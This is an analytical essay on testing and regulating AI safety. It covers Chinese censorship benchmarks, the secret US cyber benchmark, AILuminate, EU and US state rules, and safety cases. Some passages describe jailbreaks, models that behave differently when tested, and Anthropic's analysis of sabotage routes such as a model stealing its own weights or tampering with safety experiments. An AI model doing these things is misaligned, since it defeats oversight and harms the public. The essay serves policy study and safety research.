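Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 20% of hard questions and 2% of easy ones. If every question is hard, it scores 80% and fails. If the company makes 60% of the questions easy, the same model scores 90.8% and passes. The standard requires the question bank to be "representative", but the measure of this is the number of questions on each risk, so 50 easy questions about terrorism count as much as 50 hard ones. Officials have some protection against this, because companies submit their questions when they apply for approval and anyone who reads them can see whether they are trivial.

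One of the standard's examples of how to make a model safer is to build a bank of questions that produce risky answers, use it to optimise the model, and then test the model again. This is a sensible way to find and fix failures, but a score on questions the developer has just trained on is poor evidence of safety. Although the standard uses different names for the training bank and the bank used for the official score, its testing method doesn't require them to contain different questions. Monthly updates would help only if the company kept some of the new questions out of training until after the test.

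Developers can run the tests themselves or choose an outside agency, but according to Bit Wise, people in the industry said that almost nobody had chosen an agency. Self-testing gives the regulator even less protection than the ordinary audits in Gujarat, where the auditor at least worked for a different firm. Bit Wise also cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies could use forbidden training data and conceal it. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly.

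Companies must repeat the assessment after "important" updates, but the standard doesn't define "important". A company could therefore change its product and keep using the old result, as Kingspan did with its insulation.

### Preparing for the authorities' own tests

The evidence suggests that many companies do more than the minimum, probably because the authorities also test the models instead of relying only on tests that the companies write and mark themselves. Bit Wise reports that officials get access to a model before its launch and run their own tests, which may or may not resemble those in the standard.

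A press report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* describes a mandatory review in which the internet regulator ran large batches of questions through models. Companies including ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI took part. Many of the questions were about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping.

In practice, the Chinese system is close to the compromise that economic theory suggested, in which the regulator announces the subjects and hides the questions. The penalty for failing is also large, since the company may not be able to launch its product.

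The technology company NetEase has advised developers to exceed the minimums, with a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. It said the regulator's provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard does. This advice concerned the 2024 draft, but the final text kept both minimums. NetEase sells help with these rules, so it has a commercial reason to make compliance sound difficult.

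A July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, gave much larger numbers. It said the regulator required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave safe answers. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Those figures are at least ten times the minimums in the final standard. The two accounts can't both describe what every company had to do, but neither suggests the published minimum was enough.

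The *Wall Street Journal* has also reported that specialised agencies now prepare companies' models for the test. This shows that the companies take the test seriously, but only testing the models on new questions could show whether the agencies make them safer by the regulator's definition or merely tune them to questions officials have asked before.

Some evidence suggests that companies did more than prepare for known questions. Bit Wise pointed out that the draft's scored tests were simple questions and answers that didn't deliberately try to trick the model. A model could therefore pass by refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, but still describe them to a user who asked for examples of foreign misinformation. Yet Bit Wise said that such simple tricks didn't work on Chinese models on the market. Services also monitor what users type and usually end a conversation after a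 refusal, which makes it harder to try again.

### What a censorship test can show about catastrophe

The standard is mainly about controlling what a model says, especially about politics. More than half of the 31 risks fall under political values or discrimination, and the refusal test covers only those two categories. The standard is based on a technical document from February 2024, which also called for developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological and chemical weapons. The later draft dropped that passage, and the final list of risks doesn't restore it. Some dangerous answers would still fall under terrorism or threats to national security, but the standard doesn't require anyone to measure whether a model could help a competent person build a weapon.

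So the Chinese experience is much better evidence of how companies respond to a test than of whether a test can prevent catastrophe. The harm from forbidden political content depends largely on how many people see it, so a censor may be able to tolerate a model that occasionally produces it. But one complete set of instructions for a weapon may be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a 90% pass mark would be far too low for a test meant to prevent one.

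Chinese companies also had unusually strong reasons to prepare, because the government cares a great deal about political content and controls access to the market. If a government cared less about the goal of its test, companies might do only what the published text requires.

China is now working on a more centralised test. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that a research centre under the industry ministry was recruiting companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark. The centre, which helped draft GB/T 45654-2025, said that existing frameworks didn't meet the complex needs of safety governance and that industry needed a standardised testing platform. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, as well as 31 risks in five categories, the same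 numbers as in the standard. Automated stress tests and human reviewers will look for false statements, data leaks and "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

A common benchmark would stop companies from writing easy questions for themselves and make their scores comparable. Its attention to jailbreaks would also fill a gap in the standard's scored tests. But the companies that help build it could learn what it contains. The centre could reduce that advantage by taking advice from companies on methods but writing the final questions itself.

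### The American benchmark and its threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

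The test determines which models the government asks to examine, and crossing its threshold doesn't block a model's release. The order provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they might include companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies. Early access would let these companies find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use the model.

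The order is unclear about who decides what. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to determine the threshold. It then mentions sharing assessments with developers and researchers, and adds that the NSA's director shall make "such a determination" in consultation with other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes this to mean that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office takes it to mean that the agencies set the threshold and the director decides when to share assessments with developers. A published framework could have made clear which reading is correct.

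The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That may make developers reluctant to decline a voluntary review.

The review could still miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help start a pandemic but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

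### The case for keeping the benchmark secret

Keeping the benchmark secret protects it from contamination and tuning. Tuning is a concern because a developer that wants to avoid a government review has a reason to make its model look less capable.

Publishing a cyber benchmark may also be dangerous. A realistic test might require a model to break into a copy of a real system using a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing that task would help attackers. Even a list of the subjects tested could show a hostile government which attacks American officials fear most.

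These are good reasons to hide the questions, but hiding them is unlikely to make developers do much more safety work. In theory, hidden tests need a heavy penalty to be effective, and crossing this benchmark's threshold leads only to a voluntary review. The benchmark is therefore mainly a way to find out what a model can do.

The questions also have to stay secret while the test is running. If officials send them to a model on the developer's computers, the developer could record them. So the government would need to run the model on its own machines, or somewhere else the developer can't see the questions. But the Congressional Research Service points out that gathering sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems would make those systems a target for attackers.

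### What the critics want published

The White House has kept much more than the test questions secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the administration had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not disclose its contents. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and the government did not publish the framework itself, although it was unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

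More than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House in September asking for the framework. According to Semafor, their letter said the government had a fundamental responsibility to share the "parameters of the process" for reviewing models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House had previewed the framework for selected companies and had largely left out smaller developers and those that publish their models openly. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

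This is a serious objection, because developers can't look up a secret threshold, so it lacks one of the main benefits that Kaplow saw in rules. The largest companies can ask the officials they already deal with, but a small company may not learn until late in its preparations that the government wants to see its model for a month.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026). In a court filing, it argued that the executive branch was asserting new and undisclosed authority over frontier AI (Protect Democracy, 2026). In *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, Hale (2026) reported allegations that the secrecy could hide manipulation and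 corruption. These allegations are not evidence, but officials who choose trusted partners by unpublished criteria will find it hard to disprove a charge of favouritism.

According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September to four things:

- the text of the framework
- the terms that companies had seen for joining a related clearinghouse for cybersecurity information
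- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records showing the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

The government could grant the whole request, perhaps with a few lines blacked out, without helping any developer tune a model to the benchmark, because the request does not cover the benchmark's questions.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under three exemptions, for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal communications. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain some classified passages, but those can usually be removed before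 release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

### Checking a secret test for mistakes

Errors in a classified benchmark may be a greater danger than unfairness, because the people best able to find them can't see the benchmark. In a test of dangerous capabilities, broken questions make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the secret cyber benchmark had a threshold of 85% and the same share of impossible tasks as SWE-bench Verified, about 16%. A model that solved every sound task would score 84% and would not count as a covered frontier model.

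The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, with federal agencies still making the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

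This would let someone check the benchmark without publishing it, and the extra expense seems small compared with the harm a mistake could do. But the centres would be only partly independent, because they work under contracts with the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. An assessor with no stake in a developer's success may still hesitate to tell its main customer that a test is faulty. A regulator could get a second opinion from a centre sponsored by another department, or let developers challenge individual results before a panel with security clearance.

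Publishing results would provide another check on the test. If the government announced that a model was below the threshold and independent researchers then used it to break into well-defended systems, people would know the test was flawed. But Senator Budd's office wrote to ask about reports that the government had told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, to stop publishing its findings. If those reports are right, outsiders have lost one of their few ways to compare official conclusions with their own.

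### AILuminate's hidden half

A tester can avoid some of these problems by publishing part of the test. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, did this with AILuminate, a voluntary safety benchmark it released in December 2024. AILuminate measures how often an AI system gives unacceptable answers to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons publishes practice prompts to show developers what the test is like, and keeps about 12,000 others hidden for the official test.

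The practice prompts give developers the guidance that the American framework withholds, and outsiders can use them to criticise the test. A developer that trains its system only on those prompts should gain little on the hidden ones. Comparing results on the two sets can also reveal tuning. Suppose a system gives bad answers to 1% of 1,200 practice prompts and 3% of 12,000 hidden ones. If both sets are equally difficult, chance would almost never produce such a large gap, and the developer has probably tuned the system to the practice set. With only 200 prompts in each set, the same rates would mean two bad answers against six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hidden test therefore needs many prompts to detect tuning, as well as to resist it.

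AILuminate has five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". The middle grades depend on how a system compares with a reference built from small, openly available models. An "excellent" rating requires that less than 0.1% of a system's answers be unacceptable, and no system achieved this when the benchmark came out. The Chinese standard allows a hundred times as many bad answers, but the two figures can't be compared directly without knowing how hard each test's questions are.

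Even with hidden prompts, developers can learn the style of the test from the practice set, as the experiments with Chatbot Arena suggest. The original benchmark also used single prompts with no follow-up, so it didn't test how systems respond to users who persist. In October 2025, MLCommons released an early version of a second test that applies known jailbreak methods to the prompts, and most of the systems it tested gave unacceptable answers more often under attack. AI models mark the answers because there are too many for people to read, so a developer could also learn what those models tend to accept.

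Secrecy is difficult for MLCommons too. To test a commercial system, it generally has to send the hidden prompts to the company that runs the system and trust the company not to keep them. Its members include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so it also depends on some companies with an interest in the results. A government using the same design could pay for the tests itself, require companies to delete the prompts, and replace the prompts regularly in case some companies kept them.

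AILuminate also has no legal force. A developer with a bad grade can still release its product, and one that expects a bad grade can choose not to be tested. The grade matters only if customers care about it, and a customer has little reason to care whether a chatbot would help a stranger make a weapon. For that kind of harm, a hidden test needs a regulator that can require developers to take it and act on the result.

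## Goal-based duties and safety cases for frontier AI

Goal-based regulation would require AI developers to choose their own tests and show that the results are sufficient evidence of safety. Europe and California already require part of this from the largest developers. The main dispute is over who decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and what happens if it isn't.

### Principles first, rules later

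*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for starting with broad duties. It proposes that the law begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to keep the risks from frontier AI at an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers comply, and governments would urgently hire people able to judge that compliance. The law would become more rule-based as good practice emerges.

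The proposal depends on close oversight. Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a new system, and that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

They argue that a rule should be specific when people understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. They apply this test to nine safety practices from a British government paper. Rules about what developers must report can already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what governments need to know and developers have commercial reasons to withhold it. Rules against misuse should not prescribe techniques, but a standards body could set a performance standard that requires a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks.

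For model evaluations, they recommend abstract requirements in legislation, regulations and even voluntary standards. The most abstract version would require "adequate methods" for testing a system. A slightly more specific version would name the kinds of capability to test, and would require that independent third parties be involved and that the results inform release decisions. They advise against a detailed testing regime for now, which rules out a fixed set of tests.

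One of their reasons is that the science is new. Another is that a standard government procedure could miss abilities that a skilled user would find. Getting a model to show everything it can do, known as elicitation, involves giving it tools, better prompts or extra training. The most effective method varies between models, and a model's developer usually knows it best.

But the developer also has the least reason to elicit a dangerous ability well. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the 200 pathogen questions with good tools and 45% without them, and the limit is 50%. A developer that leaves out the tools will accurately report 45%, and the model will pass. An abstract duty to test adequately is therefore weak unless someone outside the company can repeat the test with more effort.

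### The assumptions two years later

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on seven assumptions:

1. The risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still new.
3. Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators are better at judging a developer's practices than at writing detailed rules.
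7. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

If some of these are wrong, they accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better.

The claims about poorly understood risks and new safety practices still look right. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, led work on what he considers the first safety case from a leading developer to cover a model that might deliberately act against its makers. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that AI safety doesn't yet have the rigour that other industries expect of a safety case and get from decades of statistics on how often things fail. Tests also go out of date quickly, as SWE-bench Verified did after 18 months.

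Outsiders have contributed more to safety research than the third assumption might suggest, even though developers have the best access to their own models. For example, researchers outside the leading companies did the work on filtering training data and on the weakness of removal methods. If a law left safety research to the developers, some of this work would be lost.

Evidence that developers' incentives are a problem has grown. Six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, indicate in their safety policies that they consider their models' risk relative to competitors' models, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. A company might weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. If each company reasons that its own decision adds little to the total risk, all of them could end up with poor safeguards. The advocacy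 group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) goes further in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, accusing each of the three leading developers of abandoning or working around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years.

Schuett and colleagues admit that developers' bad incentives aren't a clear reason to prefer either principles or rules, because a developer that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also find loopholes in a rule.

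Regulators are still short of expertise, though some have more than before. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of Europe's safety code asked for the AI safety unit of the European Commission's AI Office to grow to 100 staff, in a statement attached to the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had attracted leading researchers by paying unusually high salaries and sending recruiters to California. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develops evaluation methods but has no legal power to regulate, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* notes.

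The sixth assumption matters most and has the least evidence. A reviewer needs time, information and a willingness to object, even though criticising a plan is usually easier than writing one. The independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft signed off on a safety case without reading the reports. Bowman's team had a better experience with METR, which checked the team's work and could request information from many parts of Anthropic, but they still needed several attempts to settle what METR should ask for and which files it should see. Anthropic cooperated with METR, whereas a regulator might face a company that didn't want to help.

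The last assumption holds for companies worth many billions of dollars, but it depends on the law covering only them. Europe presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The code's drafters expected between 5 and 15 developers to have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The law would then cover companies much less able to interpret a vague duty.

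Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules, written by the government's own experts, and moved towards principles later. They think starting with rules makes sense when good safety measures already exist, people outside the industry can improve them, and legal certainty is very important. To start this way with AI, the government would first need experts who knew what rules to write.

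### Leashes or firmer standards

Coglianese and Crum (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, they object to the common demand for "guardrails" on AI. A guardrail keeps cars on a road that somebody has already mapped, but AI has too many uses, and they change too quickly, for a regulator to map them all. They prefer a leash, which lets a dog explore while a person holds the other end.

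Coglianese and Crum use "leash" to mean a management-based duty. A developer would have to identify what could go wrong, plan for it, test the system, keep records and update the plan. Outsiders might audit the results. Their example is a self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't classify her, and the human supervisor was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night.

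They accept uniform tests for some AI systems. One that controls a car's brakes, for example, can reasonably be tested like any other braking system. They also accept rules for specific dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to hurt themselves. But they doubt that uniform tests can work for general-purpose models, because the possible harms are so varied.

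Their argument is convincing against the idea that passing a set of tests makes a model safe, but less convincing against testing for a few extreme dangers. Even if a model has many uses, a regulator can ask whether it would help someone make a particular kind of weapon. A leash also helps only if the company holding it wants to restrain its model. Coglianese and Crum cite lower toxic emissions under planning laws, described earlier, and less foodborne illness after food companies had to plan for hazards. But a food company loses customers if it poisons them, while much of the damage from a misused AI model would fall on people who never bought it.

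ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the federal government set binding minimum standards for developers' published safety policies, because ARI doesn't trust developers to set their own. The standards would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. They would cover five areas of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

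ARI's plan is closer to Schuett and colleagues' proposal than it sounds, because developers would still write their own safety policies, choose their tests and explain why those tests were sufficient. The government would decide whether the explanation was good enough and could not delegate that decision. Federal staff would also test the models themselves and examine each company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams to supervise the largest banks. The two proposals differ mainly on timing. ARI wants the government to start defining an adequate policy now, while Schuett and colleagues would wait for better evidence before making most requirements specific.

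ARI would let private inspectors share the work if enough good ones emerged. Developers would pay inspectors through a fund run by the regulator, and no inspector could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. In the final phase, the government would choose one of the two inspectors for each area. Much the same changes made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest.

The standards could only become stricter, which is more questionable. ARI would allow technical requirements to relax if the public's margin of safety stayed the same, but someone would have to know how large that margin was. If a standard relied on a faulty test, the regulator might struggle to prove that removing it was safe. ARI also proposes emergency orders to halt the development or use of a model, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

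### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they have done so by following the Act's voluntary code of practice. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A developer that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

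Each signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risks. In it, the signatory divides each risk into levels, specifies which safeguards each level would require, and sets and justifies its own criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. British offshore operators similarly set their own performance standards.

The code also requires a developer to run light evaluations at chosen points throughout a model's life and to complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. If the developer finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation must use at least state-of-the-art methods, minimise the chance that a model deceives its testers, and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. In the earlier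 example, a developer that tested its model without tools would break this requirement if likely misusers had those tools.

That is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended. The code doesn't specify test questions or a pass mark, so it doesn't go out of date when a benchmark does. The drafters wanted the Commission to review it about every two years, which would be far too slow for a list of test questions.

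Developers must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exceptions, one for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to a model that already complies. Whether a model is similarly safe depends partly on comparable performance on benchmarks, which gives developers a reason to tune new models to those benchmarks to avoid outside evaluation. The AI Office could prevent this by choosing new tests for the comparison.

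According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before releasing it. The signatory must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The AI Office doesn't have to accept the report before the model goes into use, whereas HSE must accept an oil platform's safety case before the platform operates.

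The AI Office can act afterwards by demanding information, testing a model itself, ordering safeguards or having a model withdrawn. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement had begun on 2 August, with a panel of 60 independent experts to advise regulators and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

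The European Commission describes talks with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", to be followed by formal powers, including fines, where talks fail. HSE similarly resolved most failures informally, but it could also refuse a safety case, which gave companies a strong reason to cooperate before they began work. Developers will take the AI Office's talks as seriously only if it shows that it is willing to order a model's withdrawal.

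### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has catastrophic capabilities, how it reduces the risks and how it uses outside assessors. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved.

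The law requires companies to be open about testing and punishes those that break their published promises or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't prescribe any particular test, set a pass mark or require an outside evaluation. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour, although a public finding that it had misled people about safety might hurt it more.

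A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises can also discourage them from making specific ones. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to stop work if a model scores above 50% on a certain test, while another promises only to "take appropriate measures". If both models score 55% and both companies continue, the first has broken its promise and the second probably hasn't. A regulator with the power to reject vague frameworks could prevent this, but California has no such regulator.

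New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments removed a ban, included in the version the legislature passed in 2025, on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been a fully goal-based duty, because a developer could have followed all its own procedures and still broken the law.

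ARI therefore has good grounds to complain that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Illinois has gone a little further than its predecessors by requiring third-party audits, according to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. An audit can establish whether a company kept its promises, but someone still has to judge whether those promises were adequate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI has proposed a federal framework built on the three states' laws.

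### How automated driving combines a safety case with tests

The United Nations rules on automated driving use both safety cases and tests. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves in a motorway lane. The manufacturer must explain how the system works, analyse what could go wrong, and convince an assessor that the system poses no unreasonable risk to the people in the car or other road users. The assessor also examines how the company manages safety.

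The car must then pass physical tests, which include stopping for a stationary vehicle and reacting when another car cuts in. The regulation lists the types of scenario, but the testers choose details such as speeds and distances, so a manufacturer knows a car will cut in but can't prepare for just one speed and one gap. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a broader regulation on automated driving and sent it on for adoption. It follows the same approach and combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring of cars in use.

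Tests and safety cases compensate for each other's weaknesses. A driving test can't cover every junction and type of weather, so the manufacturer has to explain why good results in some conditions are evidence about others. That explanation could be well written and still wrong, but a test can quickly reveal the error, for example if the car hits a stationary vehicle.

An AI regulator that announced its test topics and wrote new questions would be using a similar design, but its task would be harder. Testers can vary a car's approach to an obstacle by changing a few numbers, but they can disguise a harmful request in countless ways. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, whereas a car does so only if someone has programmed it to.

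### Two proposals for AI safety cases

Two papers from 2024 set the terms for most later work. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out how a developer could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which they define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They group the possible arguments into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody tried to stop it.
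- **Control:** it might be capable of one, but the safeguards around it would prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause one despite the safeguards, but it wouldn't.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have proved credible judge the system to be safe.

The arguments get harder to support as models improve. The argument that a model is unable to cause harm depends on dangerous-capability evaluations, which are fairly easy to run while models are weak. Once a model can do real damage, the developer has to show that its safeguards work against a capable opponent or that the model is not inclined to cause harm.

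*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) focuses on how companies could use safety cases to show that they are keeping their own commitments, and how regulators could require them before release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

Anthropic's attempt shows how far practice is from theory. Bowman's team first planned to argue separately that Claude Opus 4 was too weak to commit catastrophic sabotage, had no intention of doing so, and would be caught if it tried. None of these arguments was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". The team thought the model had no hidden plan to cause harm, but couldn't rule out rare lapses. And no leading developer had all the monitoring needed to guarantee that it would catch an attempt.

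The team instead identified nine ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe, such as the model stealing a copy of itself or tampering with safety experiments. It gathered a few dozen smaller claims about the model and the company's defences, then used them to argue that the risk from each was low. METR and an independent team inside Anthropic both disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion.

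### Does a safety case come too late?

Feakins and colleagues argue that most work on AI safety cases misunderstands what they are for. In other industries, engineers start a safety case early in the design and maintain it until the system goes out of use. AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that nobody has found anything seriously wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of the engineering decisions behind them, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. They warn that AI developers could end up with the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case.

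Their alternative begins with a list of hazards and follows each one through the model's life. For biological weapons, a developer would consider what to leave out of the training data, how to train the model to refuse, and which safeguards to add at release, then record the remaining risk. The experiments on data filtering support this approach, because filtering may be the best chance to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, and a developer that considers the hazard only after training has missed it.

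The criticism is fair, but it applies more to what the 2024 papers emphasize than to anything essential in them. As Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, Clymer and colleagues say their method could also inform decisions about whether to continue training, and Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system. AI developers also have a good reason to rely heavily on tests of the finished product. An aircraft designer can calculate the load on a wing before building it, but nobody can yet predict all of a model's abilities from its design and training data, so careful development alone can't show that the model is safe.

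Bowman's experience supports both sides. The work revealed problems Anthropic could fix, including a fault in file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the nine routes. So even a late safety case can guide future development. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and people were using it for most of the six months or so that the analysis took.

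Clymer and colleagues suggest that good arguments could eventually become hard standards. Feakins and colleagues also object to this, arguing that a safety case should fit a particular system. In practice, hard standards and system-specific safety cases can coexist, and HSE's treatment of recognised good practice already combines them.

ALARP, which Feakins and colleagues suggest as a way to decide when a developer has done enough, is also difficult to apply to existential catastrophe. They note that the severity of such a catastrophe might seem infinite. If it were, any measure that slightly reduced its probability would have infinite value, no cost would be grossly disproportionate, and ALARP would require the developer to spend everything it had. With a finite value, ALARP sets a limit on spending. If a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion and a safeguard reduces its probability by one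 in a million, the reduction is worth £10 million. If costs become grossly disproportionate at ten times the benefit, the developer must be willing to spend up to £100 million on the safeguard. But no one has the data to tell a reduction of one in a million from one in a thousand, which would justify a thousand times as much spending.

### Risk reports and the burden of proof

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would rather companies published everything useful for judging the danger. His *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes a report that collects evidence for and against catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff. Independent experts would review it and say whether the company had removed anything important from the public version.

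His main worry is that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will make them worse at noticing that it isn't. He expects the company to continue even if the argument fails, which adds to the pressure. Haddon-Cave had a similar concern when he suggested calling safety cases "risk cases". Greenblatt also doubts that companies will produce rigorous safety cases for very powerful models. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, he argues that such a case would probably require the highest level on a published scale of security against theft, a level meant to withstand the most capable governments.

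Greenblatt himself acknowledges that a risk report may shift the burden of proof. Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and see no sabotage. If the true rate were 1%, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none. A risk report could accurately state that testers had found no sabotage, and the company might take this as permission to proceed. A safety case that had to show a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence would fail, because that would take about 3,000 trials without sabotage. On the same evidence, a regulator would have a reason to stop the release only if a safety case were required.

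Greenblatt agrees that developers should have to prove their models safe. He thinks a weak safety case won't provoke strong action, while clear evidence of danger might. He would let companies include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it. This strategy is reasonable when publication is the only sanction, but much less persuasive where a regulator can refuse permission, because a failed safety case then has an immediate consequence.

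Writing a safety case can also help people plan. One expert quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* realised, while working on a comprehensive one, that developers might need several AI models whose faults were unlikely to coincide. Greenblatt, also quoted there, expects safety cases to have only a small effect on how companies behave, especially the less responsible ones.

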